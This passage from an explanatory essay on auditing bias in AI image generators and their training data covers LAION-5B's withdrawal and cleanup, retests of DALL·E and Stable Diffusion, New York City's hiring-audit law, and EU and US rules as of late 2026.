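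The law probably explains much of the difference. Possessing or distributing images of child abuse is a serious crime in many countries, so LAION had little choice but to withdraw its dataset. A dataset that links an ethnic group with pornography may be harmful, but it is not generally illegal. The withdrawal shows that an outside audit can make a data provider act within a day, but it is weak evidence that an audit of stereotypes would do the same.

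LAION and Stanford also disagreed about how to publish the findings. LAION (2024) says it first heard of them from a Bloomberg journalist a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argues that advance notice would have let it remove the links sooner. Stanford had reported the addresses to child-protection organisations, which could try to get the pictures themselves taken down. For an audit of stereotypes, the approach in *Gender Shades* seems better. A few weeks' notice gave the companies time to start fixing the problem, and the fixed publication date meant they couldn't suppress the result.

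On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned collection. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists of known or suspected abuse images, including the 1,008 working links that Stanford had identified. Most of the other links probably no longer worked. LAION also dropped about 65 million other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious, and about 176 million in a stricter version designed to exclude most sexual content.

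LAION added no new pictures, so the cleaned collection still ends in September 2022. Its announcement doesn't compare who appears in the pictures before and after the cleaning. OpenAI found that a filter on sexual and violent pictures made women rarer in the data for DALL·E 2, and LAION's stricter filter could have had a similar effect. An auditor could check by labelling people in a sample of the 176 million dropped entries.

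### Copies and models that an audit doesn't reach

Removing a link from the official collection doesn't remove it from copies. LAION urged users to switch to the new version or delete from their old copy any links missing from the new one. This method is practical because the few illegal links are hidden among millions of harmless ones, but nobody can check whether every user followed the advice. The Stanford Internet Observatory says open datasets are difficult to recall when no central organisation hosts the pictures.

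Birhane and colleagues had warned of this problem two years before the withdrawal. Other retracted datasets had remained available on file-sharing sites and inside newer collections, and researchers used them hundreds of times in published papers in the months after the retractions. Birhane's team therefore argued that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, since it does little about the underlying problems. They preferred to keep LAION-400M open to researchers under a more restrictive licence. Their argument is weaker when a dataset contains illegal images, which nobody should distribute, but it is a good one when the problem is stereotypes. While LAION-5B was offline, outsiders had no official access to the best-known evidence of what Stable Diffusion was trained on.

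Cleaning the data also did not change the models that companies had already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". One was an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images. It stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the report, until Runway ML removed it the day before LAION's new release.

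Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer actively maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company about the model only days earlier. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, but Runway did not say so. Removing the model did not affect people who had already downloaded it.

Thiel traced the problem partly to competition, saying in Fortune (2023) that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market". An audit done after release can improve the next model's data with little effort, but repairing or recalling a model already in circulation is much harder.

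### Image generators tested more than once

No image generator appears to have gone through all five steps for stereotypes. DALL·E 2 came closest, because complaints from early users led OpenAI to make a repair in July 2022. But only OpenAI measured the improvement, so the independent re-test is missing.

OpenAI later replaced the model with DALL·E 3. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examines gender stereotypes in images of occupations from DALL·E 3 and a rival, Ideogram. Stereotypes in DALL·E 3 would not show that the 2022 repair had failed, because the newer model had different training data and its own form of prompt rewriting. Testing that repair requires running the same prompts on the repaired model while OpenAI still offers it.

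Stable Diffusion has a longer record. Its best-known early audits date from 2023, and version XL came out in July of that year, followed by version 3 Medium in June 2024. In the test by Gupta and Brown, images from version XL had a greater gender skew than those from version 1.5, which came out in 2022, or from version 3 Medium. Neither the increase from 1.5 to XL nor the decrease from XL to 3 Medium shows whether the audits worked, because the versions differ in many other ways and the test includes no record of why the developers made each change.

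Gupta and Brown also describe a "deployment gap," in which an improvement in the newest version doesn't help people who keep using an established one. Developers of an online service can replace the old model for everyone at once, but each user of an open model has to choose to switch.

Evidence from the wider market is no clearer. The 103 models that Vice and colleagues tested were about 0.2% of the roughly 56,240 text-to-image models on Hugging Face at the time, and the test did not measure stereotypes about people. The researchers introduce their work by saying there was "no concrete evidence" of how the community was responding to findings of bias. Their results describe how the models changed, but don't show whether any change resulted from an audit.

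The lack of pass marks that Smith and colleagues criticise also makes it harder for willing developers to act on an audit, because they can't tell when they have solved the problem.

Researchers could test the effect of audits by improving on the design of *Gender Shades*. They would run the same prompts on ten generators, choose five at random, publish those results and privately store the rest. Six months later, they would test all ten again with both the original prompts and some new ones, so that a developer could not pass just by fixing the published examples. The effect of publication would be:

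effect = average fall in skew among the five published − average fall among the other five

If the skew fell from 30 points to 20 in the first group and from 30 to 26 in the second, the researchers could attribute 6 points of the first group's 10-point drop to publication. Ten generators would give only a rough estimate, and developers in the second group might react to their rivals' bad press, which would make the effect look smaller. But measuring a baseline for all ten would fill the largest gap in the evidence from face analysis.

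### What happened when a city required audits

A law could, in principle, make companies complete the steps they would otherwise skip. New York City tried this for hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify job applicants. The audit has to report an impact ratio for groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these:

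impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8, which is the limit under the four-fifths rule used in US hiring. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each company. After checks and follow-up emails, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

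The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Each employer decides whether its tool does so, and two companies using identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some employers may also have had an unfavourable audit and kept it private. Several auditors said in interviews for a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This would make sense as a legal strategy, since a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

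Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios in the students' collection were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger set of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The second figure is higher partly because it counts audits, and a single audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the students' collection, 38% of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one such ratio. Neither set shows how tools with unpublished audits perform.

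Missing information made even the published figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter:

known selected ÷ (known applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (known selected + x) ÷ (known applicants + x)

Applicants whose group is unknown can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selected 50% of men and 40 of 100 known women, for an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, its selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.53. If they were all women whom the tool selected, the rate would be 60%, higher than the rate for men. The researchers acknowledge that these are extreme cases. Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below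 0.8. An audit of generated images has the same problem when software can't label many of the faces.

Some audits used test data instead of real hiring data, which the law allows when an employer has too little of its own. At least one auditor generated random scores for imaginary applicants. Employers could also pool their data, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the company that published it.

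The re-test was no more reliable. Of 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick's team could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Some employers replaced the old report at the same web address, so the researchers could compare the two only because they had saved a copy. Few reports named the tool's version, so a better ratio in the second year could reflect a repaired tool or a different set of applicants.

Enforcement was weak too. Gerchick's team knew of no enforcement action when they published. The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The state auditors also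 made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

The law did create a market for auditors and make some information public. A similar rule for image generators could avoid many of its faults. Gerchick's team recommends a central public archive, a standard format, version numbers and a ban on overwriting old audits. These would be especially useful for image generators, which companies replace often. But better records wouldn't make a developer improve its images unless the rule also defined what result was unacceptable.

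### European and US rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure than New York's law but doesn't require a public bias audit of image generators. The Act covers image generators if they count as general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that turns text into images normally counts as one if training it took more than 10²³ computing operations.

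The provider of such a model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The Commission's template asks for the types and approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets, the websites that supplied the most scraped material, the period of the crawl, and any use of customer data or AI-generated data. This duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

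A second duty, closer to a data audit, requires providers to keep technical documentation that explains how they obtained and selected their data and, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases. They must give it to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, though they still need the public summary. The Act's stricter rules on examining data for bias apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, not to ordinary image generation.

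Supporters of the summary argue that outsiders can't question a company's data without knowing roughly where it came from. An auditor could learn from a list of datasets, for instance, that a closed generator was trained partly on LAION-5B, whose contents researchers have already studied. Developers reply that detailed lists are costly to prepare and could reveal trade secrets to competitors. For anyone interested in stereotypes, the larger drawback is that the summary has to contain so little. A list of websites and crawl dates doesn't show who appears in the pictures or when the pictures were made.

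The US federal government has taken a different approach to bias. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, as Google's Gemini had done, and requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give accurate answers, respect historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not shape the output.

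Suppliers can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Under the order, officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If an agency ends a contract because a supplier broke these terms, the supplier must pay for removing the system. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to request documents such as model cards and to give users a way to report problems.

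The order covers federal purchases of language models, so it doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public and may not apply to an image generator bought on its own. It is more relevant to products in which a language model rewrites the prompt, since a developer might add words about race or gender at that step.

Its supporters rightly argue that a government agency needs accurate pictures, and that a hidden instruction can mislead people who don't know about it. Disclosing such instructions would also help auditors, who usually can't see them. Critics object that officials would decide which judgements count as ideological, and that suppliers might abandon useful fixes to protect their contracts.

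The focus on deliberate choices also puts corrections under more scrutiny than the skew they correct. Suppose a generator shows 96 men among 100 engineers because of its training pictures, and its developer adds an instruction that lowers the number to 84, matching the actual share in the US workforce. The instruction makes the images more accurate, but it is also the only step that someone could call an intentional judgement about gender. The truth-seeking principle seems to support the correction, but a cautious supplier might read the neutrality principle as a reason to leave the skew in place.
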